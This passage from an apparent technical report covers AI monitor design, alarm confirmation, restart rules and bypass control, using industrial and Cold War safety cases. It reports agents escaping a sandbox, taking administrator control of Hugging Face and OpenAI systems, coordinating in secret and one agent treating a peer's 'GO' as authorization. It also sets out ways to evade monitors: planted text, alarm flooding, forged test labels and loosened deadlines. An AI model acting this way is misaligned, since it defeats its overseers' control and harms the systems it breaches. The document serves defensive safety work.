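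Jha also explains why low agreement between monitors can be misleading. The good monitors agreed more because they found the same real backdoors, while the weak ones agreed little because each was wrong in different places, so a designer who picked the monitors that agreed least would mostly get bad ones.

The evidence is more encouraging for accidental false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of an attack. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 were each raised by only one or two models, and 19 by four or more. Requiring three of the five to agree would have removed most of the false alarms, though it could also have removed some true ones. The models may have agreed less often than Kohli's judges because they had thousands of log lines to choose from,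 while the judges all had to answer the same questions.

Changing how the logs were presented had a similar effect. When the same scenarios were given to the models in both raw and processed form, only one of 75 false alarms occurred in both forms. But 18 of the 19 widely shared false alarms relied heavily on the names of files, processes or tasks. Outsiders and AI agents can often choose such names, so a vote that filters out accidental false alarms may still be easy to trip on purpose.

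Combining different kinds of monitors may work better than combining different models that do the same job. Cunningham and colleagues tested an activation classifier and two text classifiers on attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. The activation classifier's scores correlated less with the better text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and pairing the activation classifier with a text classifier worked best. Both results held even though all three classifiers had learned from the same kind of data.

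### Counting sources instead of votes

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) measured which monitors an attacker can mislead together. Twelve monitors checked payments that an AI agent proposed. Each paired one of four small language models with one of three sources of evidence: the invoice, the company's record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. All twelve also read a note in which the agent justified the payment. In this setup, blocking a correct payment corresponds to a spurious trip, and approving a fraudulent one corresponds to a missed trip.

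Missed trips and false trips spread differently. A forged source led only the monitors that read it to approve a fraud. Text planted in the agent's note made monitors on all three sources block correct payments, and it often worked on models the attacker hadn't targeted. When Zanolini hid the note from the monitors, the false blocks almost disappeared. Designers therefore have to look separately for shared causes of missed trips and of false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand give the same warning about valves, since a jam that keeps a valve from closing in an emergency also keeps it from closing by mistake.

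Zanolini then compared voting rules in tests where most of the payments were under attack. A simple majority vote blocked 57.1% of correct payments, and the best weighted vote blocked 7.4%. Another rule approved a payment if monitors reading at least two different sources approved it, and it blocked 0.9%. The last two rules let through the same share of frauds, about 0.1%.

The source rule is a two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote among the sources. It blocks a payment only if all the monitors reading at least two of the three sources object. An attacker who forges one source controls only one vote, however many monitors read that source.

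The rule failed against one attack, which left only two monitors approving correct payments, both of which read the invoice. A forged invoice could have made the same two monitors approve a fraudulent payment, so no rule could have distinguished the two cases. Adding a simple program that compared the payment with the supplier's record solved the problem, because planted text can't influence it. If an attacker could both forge one record and mislead every language model, the system would need three such programs, each checking a separate, independent record.

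The planted text had much less effect on stronger models. It did not affect Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and it led Gemini 4 Argon to wrongly block one payment. But Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering. If every monitor had to approve, that line alone could cause frequent false blocks. Under the source rule, the other two sources would still clear the payment.

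These results come from tests on made-up payments, which monitors could check against clear records. An agent's behavior is harder to verify, and an AI company may not have three independent records of it. The company could still apply the principle by having all the monitors that read text from the web share one vote and all the network sensors share another.

### Testing for shared failure

A designer can start by listing each monitor's training data, source of labels, base model, inputs and servers, and looking for anything that two monitors share. IEC 61511 calls for a similar assessment of whether a plant's layers of protection are independent, different in kind and physically separate, and whether, for instance, whatever plugs a relief valve could also plug a sensor.

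The next step is to replay recordings already known to be harmless or dangerous and count how often the monitors make the same error. Two monitors that each flag 0.4% of harmless actions should both flag the same one about 16 times in a million if their errors are independent. If they do so 400 times in a million, about a tenth of each monitor's false positives are shared. The designer should repeat the count with dangerous recordings. These are usually much rarer, so the company will probably have to create artificial attacks to get a useful estimate.

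Watching for disagreements between monitors during normal operation is not a substitute. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error all evaluators share produces no disagreement.

The errors two monitors share in ordinary use are also a poor guide to whether an attack will mislead both. In Zanolini's second experiment, the rank correlation between how often two monitors made the same mistakes without an attack and how often an attack misled both was only −0.11. Whether they read the same source was a much better predictor, at 0.70. A testing team should therefore take each attack that works on one monitor and try it on all the others. If it misleads several, the team can hide one input at a time to find out which one carries the attack, as Zanolini did with the agent's note.

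The team should also switch off each shared server or logging service in a test environment and count how many monitors stop reporting. It should repeat all these tests whenever a monitor changes, because two monitors that used different base models may use the same one after an upgrade.

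## Confirming an alarm before or after stopping the AI

Even when several sensors agree, they may all have detected something harmless, such as an authorized security exercise. Someone still has to check whether the danger is real, and the designer has to decide what the AI may do during that check.

### Four orders of action

A shutdown system can stop the AI before anyone checks the alarm, or only after someone confirms it. It can also stop the AI if responders miss a deadline for checking the alarm, or remove the AI's permissions in stages while they check.

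| Order of action | Damage possible during the check | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker gains by flooding the responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, then confirm | None, if the stop works | Lost work every time | Longer stops, because harmless jobs wait for a responder |
| Confirm, then stop | No limit if nobody finishes the check | The responders' time | Time for a dangerous AI to keep working |
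| Confirm within a time limit, with a stop as the default | Whatever the AI can do before the deadline | The responders' time, plus lost work if they miss the deadline | False stops |
| Restrict in stages while confirming | Whatever the AI can do with its remaining permissions | Slower work and some failed tasks | Restrictions on many harmless jobs at once |

The choice between stopping first and confirming first depends on how much harm the AI could do during the check. The standard rule for the trigger threshold carries over, except that D, the harm a dangerous AI could do before someone finishes checking, replaces the cost of a miss. If p is the probability that an alarm is real and S the cost of a needless stop, stopping first is better when

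pD > (1 − p)S

Suppose 1% of alarms are real, a check takes 30 minutes, and a stopped job needs another hour to get going again. Each needless stop then wastes an hour and a half of work, which adds up to about 150 hours for every real alarm. Stopping first is better if a dangerous AI could do more harm during a 30-minute check than losing that much work would. An agent with access to a company's production systems could easily do that much harm, while one in a sandbox with no network connection probably couldn't. The same company might therefore stop the production agent before confirming an alarm, but confirm first for the sandboxed one.

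Confirming first is riskier than the formula implies, because the formula's value for D holds only if somebody finishes the check. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, a person had to sound the general alarm, and nobody did so after the first two gas alarms. A time limit caps D even if nobody responds.

Restricting the AI in stages reduces D immediately, with less disruption than a full stop. On the first alarm, for example, an agent might lose its internet connection and its passwords but keep working on local files. The effect depends on what the first stage covers. In the July incident, cutting off the internet would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face's systems. But between July 13 and July 19 they also targeted OpenAI's own networks, and they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI. To prevent that, the first stage would have had to cut off internal services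 too.

Unlike a full stop, a restriction can also warn a scheming AI that someone has noticed it while leaving it some permissions to use. Staged restriction is therefore best when the first stage removes every permission that could allow serious harm, even if that makes the agent much less useful for half an hour. OpenAI has said it is working toward tiered responses.

### OpenAI's rule as a timed default

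OpenAI's rule for its highest-priority alerts is a confirmation step with a time limit and a stop as the default. The longest an agent could keep working under it is

time until the monitor notices + 30 minutes to issue the alert + 30 minutes to settle it + 35 seconds to cut the job off

The 30 minutes for issuing the alert is a target, so it could take longer. The time until the monitor detects a problem has no fixed limit. OpenAI's reviewing model reads some agents' work only at the end of each turn, so something dangerous that starts in the first minute of a 20-minute turn could continue for about 80 minutes. The response can also be much faster. In September, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes.

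In July, pausing the agents an hour after they regained internet access would probably have been soon enough, as the earlier replay suggested. According to OpenAI's timeline, they regained access on July 8 but did not find working Hugging Face credentials until July 10. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and gained administrator-level control of several of its clusters on July 12. But they spent much of that time discovering weaknesses and sharing them with one another, and an agent that already knew the weaknesses could get much further in an hour.

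The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue. Responders don't have to show that the danger is real, because the agent is paused if they are still unsure at the deadline. This suits a monitor whose alarms are hard to interpret. But in the last few minutes before the deadline, a responder who is fairly sure that an alert is false, and knows how much a pause would disrupt, may decide that this is enough to let the agent continue.

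OpenAI's published rule doesn't specify whether one team can clear an alert alone. This matters because, of the three teams that get the page, the researchers probably know best what the job was supposed to do, and they also lose the most if it stops. A sensible version would let any of the three teams pause the job but require someone who isn't responsible for its progress to agree before it can continue.

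Someone could also weaken the shutdown by changing the deadline or the default. Extending the deadline from 30 minutes to four hours would give a dangerous agent eight times as long after responders are paged, even with the monitor, the alert and the responders still in place. Changing the default from stopping the agent to letting it continue would remove the time limit. A company should treat either change as a bypass of the shutdown, because people annoyed by false stops may find it easier to ask for more time than to ask for the shutdown to be switched off.

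### When alarms outnumber responders

If responders cannot check every alarm before the deadline, any left unchecked get the default response. In a hypothetical example, three responders are on duty when 12 alarms arrive at once, only one of them real. They have 30 minutes, check the alarms in random order and make no mistakes.

| Time per check | Alarms checked in time | Harmless jobs stopped on average, if the default is to stop | Chance that the real danger continues, if the default is to continue |
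|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 | About 3 | 25% |
| 15 minutes | 6 | 5 or 6 | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 3 | About 8 | 75% |
| More than 30 minutes | 0 | 11 | 100% |

At 20 minutes per check, each responder finishes one alarm and is halfway through a second when time runs out. The default therefore applies to nine of the 12 alarms, even though the responders do nothing wrong. At night, with one person on duty, it would apply to 11.

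A steady flow of alarms has the same effect once it exceeds what the responders can handle. Three people who each need 20 minutes per check can settle at most nine alarms an hour. If ordinary false alarms already take up six of those checks, an attacker needs to add only four an hour for some to go unchecked. Adding ten would leave at least seven an hour unchecked. If the default is to stop the AI when an alarm goes unchecked, that makes at least 56 stops in an eight-hour shift, almost all of them false.

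An attacker can flood staff with false alarms whether the AI keeps running or stops while they check, but the harm differs. If the AI keeps running, a dangerous agent can continue while its real alarm is hidden among the false ones. Stopping by default halts that agent too, so the attacker gains only if the false stops later persuade the company to loosen the shutdown. Stopping is therefore the better default for severe alarms, provided that the company can avoid granting a permanent exemption from shutdown after one shift with many false stops.

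Responders can also reduce the load by grouping alarms that have the same apparent cause. If all 12 agents had read the same suspicious web page, one person could examine the page while another looked at what the agents did afterwards. Even if the page is harmless, the responders should clear only the agents that took no suspicious action of their own, since an attacker could hide one real theft among 11 agents that merely read the page.

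An automated investigator can check many more alarms than three people can, and OpenAI already runs several automated stages before paging a person. The designer should still consider what happens when those stages are overloaded, because the agent can keep acting while an alarm waits an hour in a computer's queue, just as it can while an alarm waits for a person.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

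During the Cold War, officers sometimes had only minutes to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack was real. The best-documented false alarms came from NORAD, the joint U.S. and Canadian command that collects satellite and radar data and passes warnings to other command posts. One of those posts belonged to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the U.S. bomber force.

On November 9, 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but radars had detected no missiles and satellites had detected no launches. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. (The Air Force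 Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared.) By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

The satellites and radars were useful because they detected different things. The satellites picked up the heat of a missile's engine, while the radars tracked the missile itself (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). Some of their readings reached the other command posts directly, without passing through the NORAD computer that contained the false attack data. A responder at an AI company also needs direct access to the evidence. A responder who reads only an automated investigator's summary can't tell whether the investigator made a mistake.

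It was much easier to establish that the warning was false than to find out what had gone wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. If the officers had needed an explanation to cancel the alert, the alert would have lasted for months. Responders to an AI alarm should likewise clear it once they have good evidence that there is no danger, and leave the cause to a later investigation.

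NORAD first restricted when anyone could connect the test computer to the live system. It then moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

The next serious false alarms came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of those zeros with twos. On May 28, 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to raise an alert. On June 3 it showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

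Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and each post was seeing something different. Yet it took 32 minutes to end the formal conference about the threat, and the bomber crews' alert lasted a minute longer. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because convening the conference had triggered its launch. Similarly, if a shutdown restricts an AI in stages and clearing an alarm doesn't cancel the later stages, the AI may be stopped after everyone has agreed that it is harmless.

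Three days later the false warnings came back while technicians were running the system in its June 3 configuration to find the fault. NORAD had installed software to catch the error, but it didn't work. The bomber crews started their engines again, and that alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

NORAD and the Strategic Air Command both made lasting changes. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines and added a display that showed its staff what they were sending to others. The Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data coming straight from the sensors first. That comparison took little time and could have prevented both June alerts.

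The conferences worked as a filter. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. Only four led to the next level, which brought in senior commanders, and none led to the final one, which would have included the president. Duty officers therefore dealt with false alarms every day, but the people who could take drastic action rarely saw one.

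The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on September 26, 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning center when satellites reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radars found nothing, but they could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, so Petrov had to decide several minutes before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines. Soviet engineers later made the system compare its readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit.

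Petrov was right, but he reasoned mainly from how an enemy would behave, which is weaker evidence than a reading from an independent sensor. An attacker who knew that officers dismissed small attacks could start with a small one. Likewise, if the responders at an AI company expect a dangerous agent to do something dramatic, they may dismiss an alarm about an agent that copies a few files a day.

These officers risked an irreversible disaster whether they ignored a real attack or launched missiles in response to a false alarm. Most AI stops can be reversed, since the company can usually resume the job from saved work, but it can't take back stolen passwords or published private data. This is a strong reason to stop the AI before confirming the alarm, or at least to make stopping the default, even though nuclear commanders had to confirm an attack before launching anything. An AI pause is more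 like the order to start the bombers' engines. The Strategic Air Command gave that order before anyone had confirmed the attack, so that the bombers could take off and survive if it was real. When the warning proved false, the crews shut the engines down.

However, stopping an AI does lasting damage in some cases. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave both databases unusable. For such jobs, the designer could remove all the agent's permissions except those it needs to finish or undo its current step.

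After the American false alarms, Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if someone had first deliberately fed erroneous data into the system. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms would not cause anyone to ignore a real one. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that the false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. So the officers' good record in quiet times doesn't show how they would have done against an adversary who chose the timing.

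### Login prompts and approval under pressure

Attackers already flood people with requests for confirmation to break into company accounts. Many companies send a request to an employee's phone after someone enters the employee's password, and the login succeeds only if the employee approves it. An attacker who has stolen the password can try to log in over and over until the employee gives in. InfoQ (2022) calls this a multi-factor authentication fatigue attack.

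Repeated login requests helped an attacker break into Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web. The contractor received a request each time the attacker tried to log in, and approved one after initially refusing. Dark Reading reports that the attacker also contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, pretending to be tech support, and told them to accept the request, so the approval can't be blamed on fatigue alone.

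Uber's system had a safe default, because the attacker stayed out as long as the contractor did nothing. Flooding worked because the contractor could override that default with a tap. OpenAI's rule has the same weak point. The job should stop if the responders do nothing, so an attacker who wants a dangerous agent to continue has to get someone to clear the alert. Repeated false alerts and a plausible explanation from a supposed colleague could both help the attacker do this.

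*Number matching* makes it harder to approve a login without thinking. The login screen shows a number, and the employee has to type it into the phone. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they have nothing to type. The attacker could still send them the number along with the story about tech support, so number matching protects better against weariness and accidental taps than against deception.

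A shutdown system can similarly require evidence from anyone who clears an alarm. If a monitor reports that an agent has contacted an unknown computer, the responder could have to enter that computer's address and the number of the work order that allowed the connection. Software could then check that the two match before letting the agent continue. Stopping the agent should require no evidence. Requiring evidence to clear an alarm makes each check longer, though. In the earlier example, if each check took 20 minutes instead of 15, three people could settle only three alarms in time instead of six.

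An AI that confirms alarms may also give in to pressure. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that this was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. The first agent was working on a task, not confirming an alarm, but the episode shows why an automated reviewer should accept approvals only through a channel that the agents under review can't write to.

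### Inserting test alarms

To keep security screeners alert, airports use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so the tests are meant to make threats less rare. They are also meant to measure how well each screener does.

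The measurement works fairly well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted images into 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score on the inserted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

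Screeners found inserted test images more often than they found real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats. Scores also rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognize the same stored images. They also didn't compare screeners who saw test images with screeners who didn't, so the study is evidence that the tests measure performance, but not that they improve it.

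Another concern is that test images can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 test images, each shown with and without the threat. About one image in six looked artificial. Threats that were poorly aligned with the other items in a bag were easier to spot, but threats that seemed to pass through solid objects were not. The overall effect was small. The researchers estimated that without the poorly aligned threats, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of test images instead of 11.7%.

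An AI company could insert artificial attacks among the cases that its reviewers check. Suppose its monitor flags nine dangerous sessions and 1,000 harmless ones each month, as in the earlier example, and the company adds 30 of these tests. Tests would then make up 2.9% of all flags, about the same rate as at the airport. But they would make up 30 of the 39 cases that really look dangerous, so a reviewer who assumed that every convincing attack was a test would be right 77% of the time.

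Buser and colleagues warn of a related risk at airports, where screeners who encounter threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no test image. Covert tests with real items help prevent this. At an AI company, the reviewer should have to complete the normal response, including ordering the stop, before learning whether the case was a test. After a test, someone should also recheck the underlying session, as the screeners had to recheck the bag, because it may also contain a real danger.

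Test alarms are less useful for grading individual responders who see few of them. At the airport, each screener had to see between 93 and 189 test images, depending on the half-year, before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. If three AI reviewers shared 30 tests a month, each would take about ten months to see 100. A responder to the highest-priority alert, tested once a month, would take more than eight years. For that alert, the company could instead measure how long the whole team takes to respond and whether the stop works.

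The NORAD alarm of 1979 began with test data in a live system. NORAD could move its software tests to another site, but test alarms are useful only if they reach the people on duty. An AI company could attach test alarms to dummy jobs, so that stopping one interrupts no real work, and mark them with a label that the stopping software can read but the responders can't. The label needs protection from forgery, because anyone who could put it on a real alarm could make the software stop a dummy job while the dangerous agent kept running.

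## Investigating a trip, restarting and limiting bypasses

After a trip, someone has to find out what caused it and decide whether the system may restart. At a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, the people investigating a trip mistook an intrusion for a malfunction, and the attackers kept working in the plant's network for another two months.

### Triton at a Saudi petrochemical plant

The attackers had used malware now known as Triton or Trisis to reach the plant's Triconex controllers, which shut down processes that become unsafe. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that one controller tripped on a Saturday evening in June, when only a skeleton crew was at work. Investigators looked for mechanical and engineering causes but not for an intruder. They blamed a malfunction, and the plant restarted. In August the attackers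 tripped six controllers, and this time investigators found the attack tools. Each outage lasted about a week.

The attackers probably didn't mean to cause either trip, according to Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August one, in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack* attributes the trip that exposed them to a problem in the malware. They wanted to tamper with the safety system, and a trip drew attention to the tampering. Triton is therefore good evidence for the second link of the attack on a shutdown, in which operators mistake an attacker's trips for faults, but not that anyone has tripped a safety system to discredit it. None of these accounts describes the plant loosening its controllers after the June trip.

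Michael Toecker, an engineer who heard Gutmanis speak, pointed out that the attackers also learned from the misdiagnosis that they hadn't been caught and could carry on. Someone inducing trips on an AI system would learn the same from a quick restart.

OpenAI had a similar experience in 2026, with a crashed server instead of a trip. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first security alert to June 27. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were passing messages and reaching other systems through an internal server meant for software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the server. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and over two days closed the weaknesses they knew about. Evaluations resumed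 on July 7. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet through a different weakness.

Unlike the Saudi plant, OpenAI found the intrusion, but it repaired the route the agents had used without establishing that they would look for another. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were cooperating, although other staff had seen signs of both.

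### Preserving the evidence

The June 2017 investigation may have lost its best evidence before it began. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, told Dark Reading that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Losing power erased the processors' memory, so the laboratory could check only whether the parts worked. It found no fault and returned them. Gutmanis says instead that Schneider collected logs and then fixed what it took for a mechanical problem. If Schneider's version is right, the laboratory's result should have worried people, because a working controller had tripped and nobody knew why.

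Stopping an AI job can destroy evidence in the same way. The contents of a sandbox's memory, and any record of the model's internal activity, may exist only while the job is running. The shutdown should therefore save a copy as part of the stop, before anyone can restart the job. The copy should include:

- what the agent read, including web pages, files and messages from other agents
- its written reasoning, actions and network connections
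- the monitor's scores, its version and the trigger threshold at the time
- recent changes to the model, the monitor and their settings

Neither the agents nor the team waiting to restart its job should be able to alter this copy. Keeping everything from every session would be expensive, so a company might overwrite the full record after a few days unless there has been a trip. It should wait much longer before deleting the list of documents each agent read, because an attacker may have planted the trigger weeks before the trip.

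OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised server on July 5. That was fortunate, because rebuilding the server wiped the agents' message board from the live system.

### Sorting the trip by cause

The investigator then has to decide whether real danger, a fault or an attack caused the trip. They check for real danger first, because any damage may still be spreading.

| Cause | What the investigator would expect to find | What has to be true before a restart |
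|---|---|---|
| Real danger | The agent did something harmful or tried to | The agent can't do it again, and nothing it left behind is still usable |
| Fault | The monitor flags harmless recordings that it used to pass | The repaired monitor passes them and still catches known attacks |
| Induced trip | The agent did nothing harmful, and the trip disappears when the investigator removes one document, account or behavior | The source can no longer reach the monitor, and the threshold is unchanged |

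The condition about leftovers matters because on July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the same server, and used them to regain administrator access.

To test for an induced trip, the investigator can rerun the stopped session in an isolated environment, leaving out one input at a time. If the trip doesn't recur when a particular web page is left out, that page caused it, though its author may not have meant it to. When no outside input seems responsible, the investigator can give the same tasks to a different model under the same monitor. If only the original model trips the monitor, the cause is probably something that model does, though not necessarily on purpose, because an agent that is struggling with a task can look much the same.

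Triton doesn't fit neatly into the table. As far as anyone has reported, the plant's processes hadn't become dangerous in June, so an engineer might reasonably have called the trip spurious, but an intruder was in the safety system. For every trip, an investigator should therefore ask separately whether the condition the monitor is meant to detect was present and whether anyone had unauthorized access. Answering the second question requires security training. At the Saudi plant, engineers were responsible for the safety controllers, and the security staff didn't normally deal with them.

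### Looking for a common source

One trip may reveal little, but an investigator can look for what several trips have in common. Suppose three sessions have tripped and all three had read the same web page. If 2% of ordinary sessions read that page, the chance that three unrelated sessions would all have read it is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 125,000. If half of all sessions read it, as they might with a company's internal documentation, the chance is one in eight, and the overlap is almost no evidence of a connection. The investigator therefore has to compare the stopped sessions with sessions that didn't trip.

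The more pages an investigator searches, the more likely it is that one of them appears in every stopped session by coincidence. If agents use 1,000 pages, each of which 2% of sessions read, the chance that at least one appears in all three stopped sessions is about 1 in 125. A shared page is still worth following up, but an investigator should rerun the sessions without it before blaming its author.

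This search works even for stops too minor to investigate one by one. If a classifier blocks 4,000 harmless actions a day, software can check all of them for shared documents and accounts while a person reads a random 40. A source responsible for 5% of the blocks would appear in that sample about twice a day.

### Testing whether there are too many trips

A company also needs a way to tell a run of bad luck from a change. If trips are independent and average μ a month, the chance of three or more in one month is

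1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2)

If a shutdown is expected to trip falsely once a year, μ is 1/12 and the chance of three or more false trips in a given month is about 0.00009. That would happen by chance only once in roughly 900 years, so if it does happen, something has almost certainly changed.

The figure is for one shutdown and for calendar months. If the company counts trips over any month-long period, starting on any day, chance would produce three about once in 300 years. If it runs 100 such shutdowns, chance would produce three trips of the same shutdown in one calendar month about every nine years. Both are still rare enough that three trips in a month justify an investigation.

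Shutdowns that trip more often need a higher count before anyone should be suspicious:

| Spurious trips expected | Suspicious number in one month | How often chance alone would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 2 | Once in 25 years |
| 6 a year | 4 | Once in 48 years |
| 1 a month | 5 | Once in 23 years |
| 3 a month | 9 | Once in 22 years |

The expected number of trips has to come from a period before the trouble started, and the company should write it down at that time. Otherwise, someone can explain away a run of trips by deciding afterwards that three a month is normal.

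Process plants make a similar comparison for failures that would keep a safety device from working. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) gives the example of a plant with 500 smoke detectors, each expected to fail once in a million hours. The plant should expect about four failures a year and analyze the cause if there are more.

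The test can only rule out chance, so its result should change how the company investigates. If three people each look into one trip, each may find a plausible local explanation, so one team should take over all three investigations.

### Who may approve a restart

Nuclear plants have detailed rules for this, partly because of two failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On February 22, 1983, low water in a steam generator set off an automatic trip signal in one of its reactors. An operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, so it shut down and nobody noticed that the automatic circuit breakers had failed to open. The plant restarted the reactor, and on February 25 the breakers failed again, and it took about 30 seconds for an operator to step in. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) says that the company discovered the first failure only on February 26, when questions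 from the regulator led it to recheck the computer printout. Company officials blamed an inadequate investigation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A-panel reports on failure at plant in New Jersey* (1983).

That July, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) told plants to make sure they fully understood both the cause of an unscheduled shutdown and the response of their safety equipment before restarting. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* sets out what good practice looks like. Before a restart, the review team should have:

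1. found the root cause and the sequence of events
2. taken action to correct the cause
3. confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their limits
4. found no new safety concern, such as a cause that recurs much more often than expected

If any of these is missing, a separate committee has to assess the event. The review team's leader comes from plant management and must hold or have held a senior operator's license. A second member is an engineer trained to analyze such events. Unless both agree to the restart, the plant stays down until the committee has reviewed the trip.

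Under these rules, the June trip in Saudi Arabia would have gone to a second group of people because, according to Schneider, nobody had found its root cause. The second group might still have missed the intruder, but they would have started out knowing that the trip was unexplained.

An AI company could adopt the same arrangement for serious stops. One approver would come from the team that runs the job, because that team knows what the agent was supposed to do. The other would be a safety or security engineer with no stake in the schedule. Either could block the restart. The third condition also applies. If a responder kills a job by hand seconds before the automatic stop would have acted, someone should check that the automatic stop would have worked. With OpenAI's Control Room, for instance, they could check the logs to confirm that the engine started refusing the job's requests within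 35 seconds.

Requiring two approvers would be excessive for a paused session that sets work back two hours. One responder could restart it, and software could release a single blocked action after a second check. The company should decide in advance which stops need which level of approval, since people who are losing a training run will be tempted to call the stop minor.

### Holding the threshold until the cause is known

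Operators facing repeated trips will want to raise the trigger threshold, which is the right remedy only if the threshold was too low for harmless work. But raising it may stop the trips whatever their cause, leaving investigators with fewer cases to compare and managers with less reason to pay for an investigation.

False stops continue while the company investigates, so it helps to compare the work they waste with the risk of raising the threshold early. Suppose the investigation will take long enough for two more false stops of a training run, each wasting 1,000 hours of work, and a successful attack would do as much harm as losing 100,000 hours. Waiting then does less harm on average if there is more than a 2% chance that raising the threshold would let an attack through. For a shutdown that guards against severe harm, a company that can't explain its trips would find it hard to argue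 that the chance is lower than that. For a monitor that prevents minor problems in a sandbox, the company could reasonably raise the threshold first and investigate later.

Sometimes an investigation doesn't find the cause of a trip. NORAD never reproduced its 1979 failure, but it moved software testing to another site, which made a repeat less likely whatever the exact cause had been. Similarly, an AI company can restart the system with the same trip threshold and more detailed recording, but without inputs such as internet access or outside documents. If the trips stop, the company can restore those inputs in stages to find out which one contributed to them.

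This can take months. If one of eight kinds of input is causing the trips, restoring half of the remaining candidates each round would identify it in three rounds. But if trips had been averaging three a month, a month without any would still happen by chance 5% of the time, so each round has to last about a month. An attacker who notices the restrictions can also stop causing trips until they are lifted. The company should therefore keep the investigation open after the trips stop, and treat the next unexplained trip as part of it.

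If the trips continue and the restricted system is useless, a higher threshold may be the best choice left. Hauge and Lundteigen list frequent false alarms that stress operators as a legitimate reason for modifying a safety system. They treat the modification as a design change, so the plant analyzes its effects, gets approval from an authorized person, and updates the documents. For an AI shutdown, this would mean measuring the miss rate at the new threshold and having someone outside the affected team accept it in a document stating that an attack has not been ruled out.

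### How process plants control bypasses

A plant sometimes has to bypass a safety device to test or repair it, or to start up the plant. IEC 61511 allows this under certain conditions. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes clauses that require the plant to apply substitute measures that keep it safe while the device is disabled, and limits such as a maximum duration for the bypass. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, quotes another clause that allows the plant to keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis supports the substitute measures.

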